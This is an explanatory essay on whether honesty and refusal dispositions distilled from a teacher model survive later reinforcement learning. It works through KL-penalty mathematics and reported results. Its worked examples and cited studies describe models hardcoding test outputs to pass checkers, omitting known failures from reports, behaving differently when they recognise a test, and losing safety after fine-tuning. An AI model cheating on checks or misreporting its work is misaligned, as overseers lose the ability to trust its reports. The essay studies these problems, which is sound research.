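# Whether dispositions distilled from a predecessor survive a successor's later capability training

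## The two stages of training and the question they raise

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often train a new model to imitate an older one, which passes on much of the older model's behaviour at low cost. They then train the new model further on hard tasks until it outperforms the older one. The imitation stage is called distillation. The older model is the teacher, or predecessor, and the new one is the student, or successor. Researchers know much less about how the further training affects behaviour the student learned from the teacher, such as honesty or a reluctance to do harm.

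Suppose a developer distils a student model from a teacher that reports its own mistakes. When the teacher's code fails a test, it says so at the end of its answer, and the student does the same. The developer then trains the student for months with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A program runs the student's code against a set of tests and gives a reward when they pass, but nobody grades what the student writes about its failures. The student becomes a much better programmer than the teacher. Does it still report its mistakes?

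Parts of this case already exist. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow each answer with a "confession" of any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. On tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. A newer model can also be less candid than the one before it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Because this finding compares finished models, it cannot show which stage of training made the difference.

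Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They started with a small model that had learned from example answers, not from a teacher model's probabilities, to admit failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. On average, the disposition seems to have survived, since the share of failures that the model admitted went from 0.677 to 0.628 across 20 runs of the same recipe. But individual runs ended anywhere from 0.257 to 0.903, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490. The same recipe can apparently produce models of roughly equal skill that differ widely in how often they admit failure.

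### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, even when the model could act otherwise. It differs from a skill, which is the ability to do something. The coding student may be able to notice a failed test and report it, and still not do so. Skills and dispositions can be hard to tell apart, however. Feng and colleagues split the reporting of a failure into checking the answer, starting a report and completing the admission, and found that a model can do some of these steps without the others. A student that has stopped checking its work looks the same as one that checks but doesn't report what it finds.

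A disposition is also more than a single trained response. It is a general tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, including kinds absent from the model's training data. A single refusal is only weak evidence of that tendency, since a model may refuse a request for bomb-making instructions because the wording resembles requests in its training data. Refusals are easy to count, however, and much of the research relies on them. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A lower ASR is safer.

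It is unclear whether language models have dispositions in this sense. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models, each under five persona instructions, and compared their value-alignment scores. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance. The underlying model accounted for the other 21%, which is some evidence of a tendency that persists across prompts. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is more sceptical, because a habit of answering in one direction can be mistaken for a trait.

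Asking the model about its own dispositions does not help much either. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues gave 25 models realistic dilemmas and sampled 20 answers to each. Models that described themselves as unimpulsive often recommended the impulsive action. Showing that a disposition has survived therefore requires testing the model's behaviour in many situations, with repeated samples.

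### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Distillation trains the student to match either the text the teacher produces or the probabilities the teacher assigns.

In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it there. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your moves. The grandmaster rarely gets into a beginner's positions, so the beginner rarely sees how to play them. The same gap could matter for candour, because a strong teacher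 makes few elementary errors and its text will contain few admissions of them.

Training also needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The standard one is the KL divergence:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it generally changes if P and Q swap places. Forward KL, KL(teacher || student), averages over what the teacher would write, while reverse KL, KL(student || teacher), averages over what the student would write.

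An invented example shows how much the direction can matter. A test has just failed, and there are three possible remarks, each of which counts as one token for simplicity.

| | "The test failed" | "My fix did not work" | "All tests pass" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Student B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

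For student B the sums are:

- Forward: 2 × 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.35) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30) = 0.343 − 0.034 = 0.31 nats
- Reverse: 2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.495) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01) = −0.243 + 1.020 = 0.78 nats

Student A is exactly as honest as the teacher but has nearly dropped one of the two wordings. Student B keeps both wordings but makes a false claim 30% of the time. Forward KL still puts student B closer to the teacher, because the teacher almost never makes the false claim, so the average gives it almost no weight. Reverse KL puts student A closer.

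Reverse KL is not the safer choice in general, though. If a teacher adds a warning in only 5% of cases and the student never adds one, the reverse KL is just ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) uses the common terms "mode-covering" for forward KL, which pushes the student to keep every continuation that is plausible under the teacher, and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, which lets the student settle on a few of them.

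Developers often pair forward KL with off-policy training and reverse KL with on-policy training, but the two choices are separate. *OPD Before RL* (2026) applied forward KL to text the student had generated, and got better scores and more varied output than with reverse KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied both choices and found that forward KL raised the student's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens) and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of the text's source. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller.

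Variety at this stage could affect what later training can preserve, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors the model still sometimes produces. In coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that even directly rewarding a model for reporting failures could not reinforce those reports once they had disappeared from its sampled answers.

### The training that comes afterwards

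A student model trained to match a teacher tends to end up about as capable as the teacher, so developers who want a better model follow this with capability training, meaning any later training intended to raise skill. Capability training takes two main forms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model fixed example answers and makes each token in them more probable. Off-policy distillation is SFT on text written by a teacher model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the model's own attempts instead. The model tries a problem several times, a checker tests each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker may run code or compare a final number with the known answer. The reward is usually one number for the whole attempt, and it does not measure candour.

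Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the model from changing too much. They pick a fixed reference model, usually a copy from just before reinforcement learning began, and train for

reward − β × KL(trained model || reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.04 and a divergence of 5 nats, a correct answer worth 1 is worth 0.8 after the penalty. Several recent recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out, and Feng and colleagues did the same in their main runs.

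Thinking Machines divides model training into pre-training, which teaches language and general knowledge from huge amounts of text; mid-training, which adds knowledge of particular fields; and post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. SFT is used in both mid-training and post-training, while RLVR belongs to post-training. Distillation has no fixed place, but many leading developers now put it after reinforcement learning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The makers of DeepSeek-V4, for instance, first train a separate expert for each field and then distil all the experts into one model, partly because skills from one stage of training tend to degrade in the next.

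Distillation followed by reinforcement learning, the order in the opening case, is also in use. *OPD Before RL* treats distillation as a warm start. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, whose distilled student's score on a mathematics competition rose from 55.0% to 67.6% after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers mathematics, science questions and computing time, but not behaviour.

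### Failed transfer, erosion and masking

If the finished student hides its mistakes, there are three quite different things that may have happened.

The student may never have acquired the disposition. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, succeeded against o1-mini itself only 3.1% of the time. The paper's hypothesis is that the students learned the surface form of the refusals without the principles behind them.

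Alternatively, the disposition may have transferred and then eroded. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled two students from one safe teacher, one off-policy and the other on-policy. Straight after distillation, their ASRs were 0.31% and 0.16%, respectively. After both were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, the off-policy student's ASR rose to 15.47% and the on-policy student's to 5.16%. Testing only before the fine-tuning would have made the students look equally safe, while testing only afterwards might have suggested that off-policy distillation had transferred little of the teacher's safety to begin with.

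The remaining possibility is masking, in which the tendency is still there but the test no longer brings it out. Feng and colleagues found signs of this. In the answers their model had learned from, a paragraph break came before the admission of failure. When they inserted that break into the answers of trained models, admissions became more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make admissions any more consistent. Some of the models that did not admit failure on their own had evidently kept the behaviour but no longer reached it in the usual way.

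Telling these apart takes at least three measurements with the same test: on the teacher, on the student straight after distillation, and on that student after capability training. If the teacher reports its failures and the newly distilled student does not, the transfer failed. If the reporting rate falls only between the second and third measurements, the cause is erosion or masking. To tell which, researchers can reword the prompts, change the answer format or supply a cue such as the paragraph break. If the rate then recovers, that points to masking. They should also give the same cue to a model that never had the disposition, since a strong enough cue will make almost any model admit to failures.

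Even then, a single run is weak evidence. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through reinforcement learning and continued from that exact state ten times, changing only the later randomness. In the set of continuations with the widest spread, final admission rates ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. Also, candour about failure can only be measured when a model fails. A better student fails less often and on harder problems, so its admission rate covers a different set of mistakes from a weaker student's unless researchers correct for this.

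### What counts as survival

The least demanding standard for survival is that the student shows the behaviour at the same rate on the same kind of test. If the student admitted 68% of its failures before capability training, it meets this standard by admitting about 68% afterwards.

Under a stricter standard, the student must also show the same behaviour in new situations. For example, a student that admits failed unit tests should also admit that it skipped a file or guessed at a figure in a report. This standard is closer to what "disposition" means, because the rate of a behaviour on one test could come from a habit tied to one format.

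The strictest standard requires the same behaviour under pressure, when candour has a downside. The user may be impatient, or an admission may mean that the task counts as failed. OpenAI's stress tests of confessions partly test this. They provoked the model into misbehaving, but during its training nothing in a confession could lower the reward for the main answer. The coding student lacks this protection, so an admission could lower its reward.

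Most studies measure only the rate, for practical reasons. Researchers can measure it by running an existing set of prompts before and after training, and they need a cheap measurement if they are to repeat the training. Testing new situations takes more work. Taubenfeld and colleagues needed three people to check each of their roughly 2,300 scenarios and ten more to judge the right action. Behaviour under pressure is even harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well there and differently elsewhere. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than GPT-6 Astra did, so a pressure test that worked on the teacher may be less informative about a more capable student.

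## Why a distilled successor stays near its teacher's competence

The distillation loss is lowest when the student copies its teacher exactly, and any departure from the teacher raises it, even an improvement. In practice, training never reaches that minimum, and some students outperform their teachers.

### The lowest point of the loss

Write S(x) for the probability the student gives to a token x, and T(x) for the teacher's. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln z never exceeds z − 1, and equals it only when z = 1. Set z = T(x)/S(x), multiply both sides by S(x), and add up over all tokens:

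Σ S(x) ln( T(x)/S(x) ) ≤ Σ T(x) − Σ S(x) = 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the reverse KL with its sign flipped, so reverse KL can't go below zero, and it reaches zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. Swapping S and T proves the same for forward KL. The average loss from training on text the teacher wrote is also lowest when the student matches the teacher, because it equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change.

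Suppose the teacher makes the right move at one step of a maths problem with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. Three possible students compare as follows.

| Student's probability of the right move | Reverse KL from the teacher (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |

The distillation loss measures how far a student's probabilities are from its teacher's, regardless of which move is correct. If the teacher chooses the right move 60% of the time, a student that chooses it 90% of the time has a higher loss than one that chooses it 30% of the time. In on-policy distillation, the 90% student gets a score of ln(0.6/0.9), or about −0.41, for the right move, so training makes that move less likely.

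Developers want this property and work to preserve it. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to save computation by comparing student and teacher on only the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each step. With the shortened list, matching the teacher no longer minimizes the loss, so they added a correction term that moves the minimum back to the teacher.

### Below the teacher's level

The proof says where training is heading, but not how it compares with reinforcement learning along the way. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models tested this on a student with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through off-policy distillation. From that one starting point they ran reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation separately, on mathematics and coding problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these results for AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a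 set of programming problems:

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'24, at least one of 64 attempts correct | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation clearly did better, with a tenth of the compute. But the two teacher models in the Qwen3 project score 81.4% and 85.7% on AIME'24, so the student was still approaching a level that other training had already reached. Much of that other training was reinforcement learning, which raised the larger teacher's score from 70.1% to 85.1%. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude the compute used to train the teachers.

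A more recent comparison gives the same ordering. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student that initially averaged 22.5% on eight mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 30.8%, while ordinary on-policy distillation raised it to 39.4%. So distillation can be the better choice while the student is below its teacher. Once the student has caught up, it needs reinforcement learning or another source of new information to improve further.

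Many distilled students never match their teacher's competence. One reason is that a teacher grading a student's work has to judge from the point the student has reached, and Ma, Liu and colleagues found that teachers solve fewer problems when continuing a student's partial attempt than when starting from scratch. Training the teacher on such continuations before distillation raised the student's average score to 47.7%.

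A stronger teacher does not automatically help. Ma, Wei and colleagues replaced a maths teacher they had trained from the student's starting checkpoint with a much larger and better model, Qwen3-235B. The student then scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME problems, compared with 65.3% under the weaker teacher and 54.5% before any distillation. At the start, the large model's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the weaker teacher's were, measured by KL divergence per token, and most of the scores it gave the student were negative. The Qwen3 developers may have avoided this problem by first training their student on the teachers' text. Thinking Machines points out that such training can make new tokens probable, whereas training with reverse KL mostly selects among outputs the student can already produce.

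### Students that outperform their teachers

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* is the most direct challenge to the idea that a teacher's competence limits its student's. In that 2026 paper, researchers damaged a small model by fine-tuning it too hard on school mathematics, then used it as the only teacher for another copy of the original model. The student scored higher than the teacher on all three tests.

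| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Damaged teacher | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |

The paper's explanation is that the teacher's predictions for the next few words were still good, but its own answers tended to reach bad positions. A student that writes its own answers can learn from those predictions without being led into those positions. This seems plausible, but it holds only while the imitation is incomplete, because a student that matched the teacher in every context would reach the same bad positions. On two of the three tests, the student also scored between the original model and the teacher, as one would expect if training had moved it only part of the way down to the teacher's level. Only the mathematics score rose above the original's, by 1.8 points,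 in one small model.

The result also matters for dispositions, because the incomplete imitation that keeps a student from learning some of its teacher's faults may also keep it from learning some of the teacher's good traits.

A student can also start out more able than its teacher and take only one trait from it. The loss applies only to the prompts used in training. If these are all harmful requests, the loss doesn't directly train the student to copy the teacher's weaker mathematics, although changes made for one kind of prompt can affect responses to others. Researchers have distilled safety from a small teacher into larger students this way. This exception is perhaps the most useful one for a developer with an older, well-behaved model and a newer, more capable one, because the older model only needs to be good at the behaviour being distilled.

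Changing the training method can also let a student surpass its teacher. On a set of logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation left a student with 0.6 billion parameters below its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a modified method that raised the same student above that score. The student's small size therefore did not explain its earlier shortfall. However, the ordinary run had collapsed midway before recovering, so instability may account for part of the difference.

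Self-distillation gets past the ceiling by giving the teacher information the student lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program, and if the program crashes, the same model rereads its answer alongside the error message. If the error was a division by zero, the model now gives lower probability to the tokens that caused it. Training moves the model's predictions without the message towards its predictions with the message. This method scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of ordinary reinforcement learning.

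The loss is still lowest when student equals teacher, but here the teacher improves along with the student. The new information comes from running the code, as it does in reinforcement learning. This is a drawback for inherited values because the teacher is now the current model. If the student has become less candid, its teacher probably has too, and there is no older model to pull it back. Hübotter and colleagues did find that training was more stable when they made the teacher change slowly or blended it with the initial model, but they tested skills, not values.

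### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in the 2010s to turn the ceiling into a staircase. If a student can only match its teacher, then strengthen the teacher first. The scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats two steps:

1. Amplification: a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current model, splitting each question into parts and handing the parts to the copies. This is slow and expensive, but the answers should be better than one copy could give alone.
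2. Distillation: the developer trains a new model to produce those answers directly and cheaply. The new model then supplies the copies for the next round.

The student becomes better than the unaided teacher, but not better than what it was trained to match. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network then learned to suggest those.

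Majority voting is a much simpler form of amplification. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If that majority is distilled perfectly into a student, a majority vote among five copies of the student is right 81% of the time.

Now suppose the question is whether to admit that a test failed, and the model admits it 40% of the time. The same procedure lowers the rate to 32% and then to 19%. Amplification strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. In Christiano's version, a person directs the work and may notice the problem, but the example shows why better answers don't guarantee better values.

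The scheme therefore depends on several assumptions about values. The first model must be trustworthy enough to build on. Amplification must then preserve that trustworthiness, which it may not do even if every copy is honest, because a copy that sees only a small part of a task can contribute to a result it would have refused to produce if it had seen the whole. Distillation must pass on the amplified system's dispositions as well as its answers, including in situations that training rarely covers. All of this must hold in every round. If each round kept 98% of some disposition and the losses compounded, about 82% would be left after ten rounds.

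Christiano's main argument for thinking distillation could be safe is that the amplified system is more capable than the student it trains, so it can examine and correct the student's work. That seems right for faults that show up in the work. Greater capability helps less if the student behaves well whenever the overseer is looking, or misbehaves only when given an unusual prompt.

The assumption about values is harder to defend in the coding case, where a developer replaces amplification with reinforcement learning. Amplification at least draws on the model's existing dispositions, because a person produces the improved answers by working with honest copies of the model. Reinforcement learning rewards any code that passes an automated check, regardless of which dispositions produced it.

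### Training specialists first and distilling them last

Several large developers, including DeepSeek, now run this kind of cycle with reinforcement learning as the strengthening step. They train copies of one model as specialists and merge them by distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists has entirely replaced the final stage of the company's previous recipe, which was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field.

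Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) follows the same order and lists safety alignment among the specialist fields, alongside search, coding and mathematics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes eleven specialists, including one trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. NVIDIA still runs a round of general reinforcement learning on the student first. It then distils twice, training some new specialists from the student produced by the first distillation. In autumn 2026, NVIDIA used another version of two-stage distillation for the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

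The merged student is usually better overall than any one specialist, but it rarely beats a specialist by much in that specialist's own field. On a scale where 0 is the student before distillation and 1 is the specialists' level, Ma, Wei and colleagues measured a merged student at 0.94. They then trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from that student, which raised the specialists' level to 1.03. A second distillation brought the student to 0.99. As in Christiano's scheme, the student improved in the second round because its teachers had improved first.

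NVIDIA's figures show how uneven the transfer can be:

| Test | Student before distillation | Specialist | Student after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |
| OmniScience (avoiding made-up answers) | 46.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 |

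On Terminal Bench, the student outperformed its specialist, and NVIDIA suspects that skills from the office-work specialist carried over. Xiaomi's student also scored 94.1% on AIME 2025, against 93.9% for its mathematics specialist, but Xiaomi by default adds a reward for correct results to the distillation signal, so the gain can't be attributed to imitation alone. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in the later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep the student from being limited by any single teacher's ability. By contrast, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with distillation as the only objective.

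The last row of NVIDIA's table measures the behaviour closest to a disposition, declining to answer when unsure. The student closed 80% of the gap to the specialist trained to do this, compared with 17% on the expert questions. NVIDIA's explanation is that distillation works best on choices the student already sometimes makes, such as declining to answer, whereas the missing reasoning skills came from training data the student had never seen. If that is right, some dispositions may be easier to distil than skills that are hard to acquire. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour on one test.

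### Where values have to survive

When distillation comes last, capability training can still wear away a model's values, but the danger moves to the specialists. NVIDIA's software specialist, for example, received its final reward when hidden tests passed. To stop it from cheating, the developers deleted the repository's later history, which contained the correct solution, and blocked commands that could fetch it from the internet. These measures guard against one kind of dishonesty, but they don't reward the specialist for saying that its fix did not work.

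The final distillation then copies the specialist's behaviour, including any changes its training introduced. In these pipelines, the developer sends each prompt to the teacher for that field, so a coding prompt goes to the coding specialist and a harmful request goes to the safety specialist, if there is one. Suppose the coding specialist no longer mentions failed tests. The ceiling argument applies to its candour as much as to its skill, because the loss on coding prompts is lowest when the student is equally silent. Even a perfectly honest safety specialist can't correct this, because it never receives those prompts. The student could end up candid about one subject and evasive about another, especially since Feng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning recipe can differ widely in how often the model admits failure.

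One of two ways to prevent this is to make sure the values survive in every specialist, which is easier to check when the specialists are trained separately. Ma, Wei and colleagues note that when one specialist's training goes wrong, developers can restart it without disturbing the rest. They could do the same for a specialist that fails an honesty test, if someone runs one before merging. Neither NVIDIA's nor Xiaomi's table of merger results includes a safety benchmark, even though both companies trained a safety specialist.

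The alternative is to restore the values during the final distillation, using a teacher that still has them. Some pipelines already use a copy of the student that could serve as this teacher. NVIDIA uses the student's own earlier checkpoint as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers, and MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen copy of the student to limit drift on some prompts. According to Hugging Face, GLM-5's developers finish with a distillation pass from an earlier checkpoint to recover lost abilities. However, distilling from an earlier copy doesn't guarantee that the student will match it. In Xiaomi's results, the best available teacher for creative writing was the student before the merger, and the student's score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

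## How later training changes a disposition it never mentions

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more common, along with whatever else those answers tend to contain. This can change a coding specialist's honesty even if its reward depends only on passing hidden tests. Honesty declines if cheating attempts pass more often than honest ones, and stays the same if both pass equally often. When training includes a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact size of the decline at the optimum.

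### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model writes the complete answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

E_p[r] − β KL(p || p_ref)

where E_p is the average over answers drawn from p. To find the maximum, give every answer a weight w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) and write Z for the average weight under the reference model, E_ref[w]. Multiplying each reference probability by its weight, then dividing by Z so that the total is 1, gives

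p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging, r(y) = β ln( p*(y)/p_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r turns the quantity to maximise into

β ln Z − β KL(p || p*)

β ln Z does not depend on p, and the KL term is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimum.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls p* an "exponential tilt" of the reference model. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(p || p*), the same reverse KL that on-policy distillation minimises. It therefore amounts to distilling from an imaginary teacher, the reference model with its rewarded answers made more likely.

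### How far a disposition moves

Now let s(y) be 1 if an answer shows some disposition and 0 if it doesn't. The reference model shows the disposition at the rate E_ref[s]. At the optimum, the rate is

E_ref[s·w] / E_ref[w]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E_ref[s·w] = E_ref[s] E_ref[w] + Cov_ref(s, w). Dividing by E_ref[w] and subtracting the old rate leaves

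change in rate = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

A disposition unrelated to reward has zero covariance, so its frequency doesn't change. A disposition becomes more common if it tends to raise reward and less common if it tends to lower it. The covariance is also zero if the reference model shows the disposition every time, because there are then no answers without it for training to make more likely.

The result depends on what s counts. For the student that admits its failed tests, the share of all answers that contain an admission will fall during training because the student fails less often. The share of failures that it admits is a better measure of candour, and the formula predicts no change in that share. With a pass-or-fail reward, every failed answer gets the same weight, exp(0) = 1, so the mix of candid and silent failures on a given prompt stays the same.

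Feng and colleagues' runs fit this prediction on average, since the share of failures admitted fell only slightly. The formula doesn't explain why individual runs ended so far apart. It describes an exact optimum, whereas a real run learns from a limited number of sampled answers and stops before reaching that optimum. If the reward doesn't depend on a behaviour, it won't correct accidental drift in that behaviour.

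### Honesty on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a newly distilled student makes an honest attempt at a coding task 90% of the time. In the other 10% it cheats, for instance by writing a program that returns the expected test outputs without solving the problem. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. With β = 0.5, the weight exp(reward/β) is 7.39 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

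On easy tasks, both kinds of attempt pass half the time. Their average weight is the same, 4.19, so honesty stays at 90%.

On hard tasks, honest attempts pass only 5% of the time and cheating always passes:

- Honest: 0.9 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 7.39) = 1.19
- Cheating: 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74

Honesty falls to 1.19/(1.19 + 0.74), or about 62%. The covariance formula gives the same answer: −0.546/1.926 is a drop of 28 percentage points.

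As β approaches 0, failing answers disappear. The remaining answers are the honest passes, originally 4.5% of all attempts, and the cheating passes, originally 10%. The honest share therefore approaches 4.5/14.5, or about 31%.

Even this figure assumes that the student learns to produce its rare honest successes reliably. Suppose instead that it can learn when to cheat but gets no better at honest work. Choosing honesty then has an expected reward of 0.05 and a weight of exp(0.05/β), and the outcome is worse:

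| β | Honesty if the student learns to repeat its honest successes | Honesty if its honest work doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 7% |
| approaching 0 | 31% | 0% |

A larger β protects honesty here, but only by lowering reward. In the middle column, the student passes 32% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.2. With a pass-or-fail reward, β can change only the balance between passing and failing answers. Every failing answer in this example is honest, so a larger β preserves honesty by keeping more of the failing answers.

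The gap between the success rates of honest attempts and cheating matters more. If honest attempts passed half the time and cheating always passed, the honesty rate would tend to 82% as β approached 0. If honest attempts passed 1% of the time, it would tend to 8%. Capability training is meant to make the student better than its teacher, so it has to include tasks that the teacher's methods, and therefore the student's, rarely solve. On those tasks, the student gives up the most reward by being honest. Easy tasks don't offset this, because training changes the student little on tasks it almost always solves honestly.

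In the example, a developer also partly controls how thoroughly the student first learns the disposition and how often cheating passes the checker. If the student initially cheated in only 0.1% of attempts, honesty on the hard tasks would approach 98%, though a task that honest attempts never solved would still end in cheating. If cheating never passed the checker, honesty would rise towards 100%.

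But perfect checkers are rare, and models do learn to exploit faulty ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. In that model, even the complete training record does not help a developer detect those answers. The coding student's pass rate would climb towards 100% in much the same way whether the student was learning to program or to cheat.

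### What happened to refusals

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, applied the same mathematics to safety and then tested it on real models. Their first theorem is the tilted optimum. Their second gives the covariance term as an upper bound on how far the safety rate can move, although their proof shows that it is the exact change. It follows that safety stays constant when it is statistically independent of success. For cases where the two are related, they prove a worst-case bound:

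|change in safety rate| ≤ √χ²(p* || p_ref)

The χ² divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of (p*/p_ref − 1)² under the reference model.

The experiments compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Six had gone through RLVR on mathematics or code, and two through SFT on worked mathematical solutions. Each model answered 1,418 prompts from five benchmarks covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other harmful requests, and an automated classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not. The rate of harmful answers fell by 0.032 on average after RLVR and rose by 0.2475 after SFT. When a different automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, the score fell by 0.019 after RLVR and rose by 0.828 after SFT.

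The contrast between the two methods is large, but the small average improvement after RLVR is misleading. Weighting each benchmark by its number of prompts reproduces the published averages and gives a figure for each model:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
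| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms. Only the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, and that model had little room to get worse because it already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. Its improvement may not reflect more refusals. The classifier's instructions exclude vague or very short answers from those counted as harmful, so a model that became less coherent would also look safer. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the REINFORCE++ run cut the classifier's harmful-answer rate from 0.626 to 0.380, while the other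 judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76.

The other four RLVR runs all made their models somewhat more harmful, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The aligned 32B model, the closest of these to a well-behaved student, changed most. Its harmfulness rate on BeaverTails rose from 0.099 to 0.157, about four times the standard error of the difference, while its results on the four smaller benchmarks hardly changed. Safety eroded far less than in the two SFT models that started from the same place.

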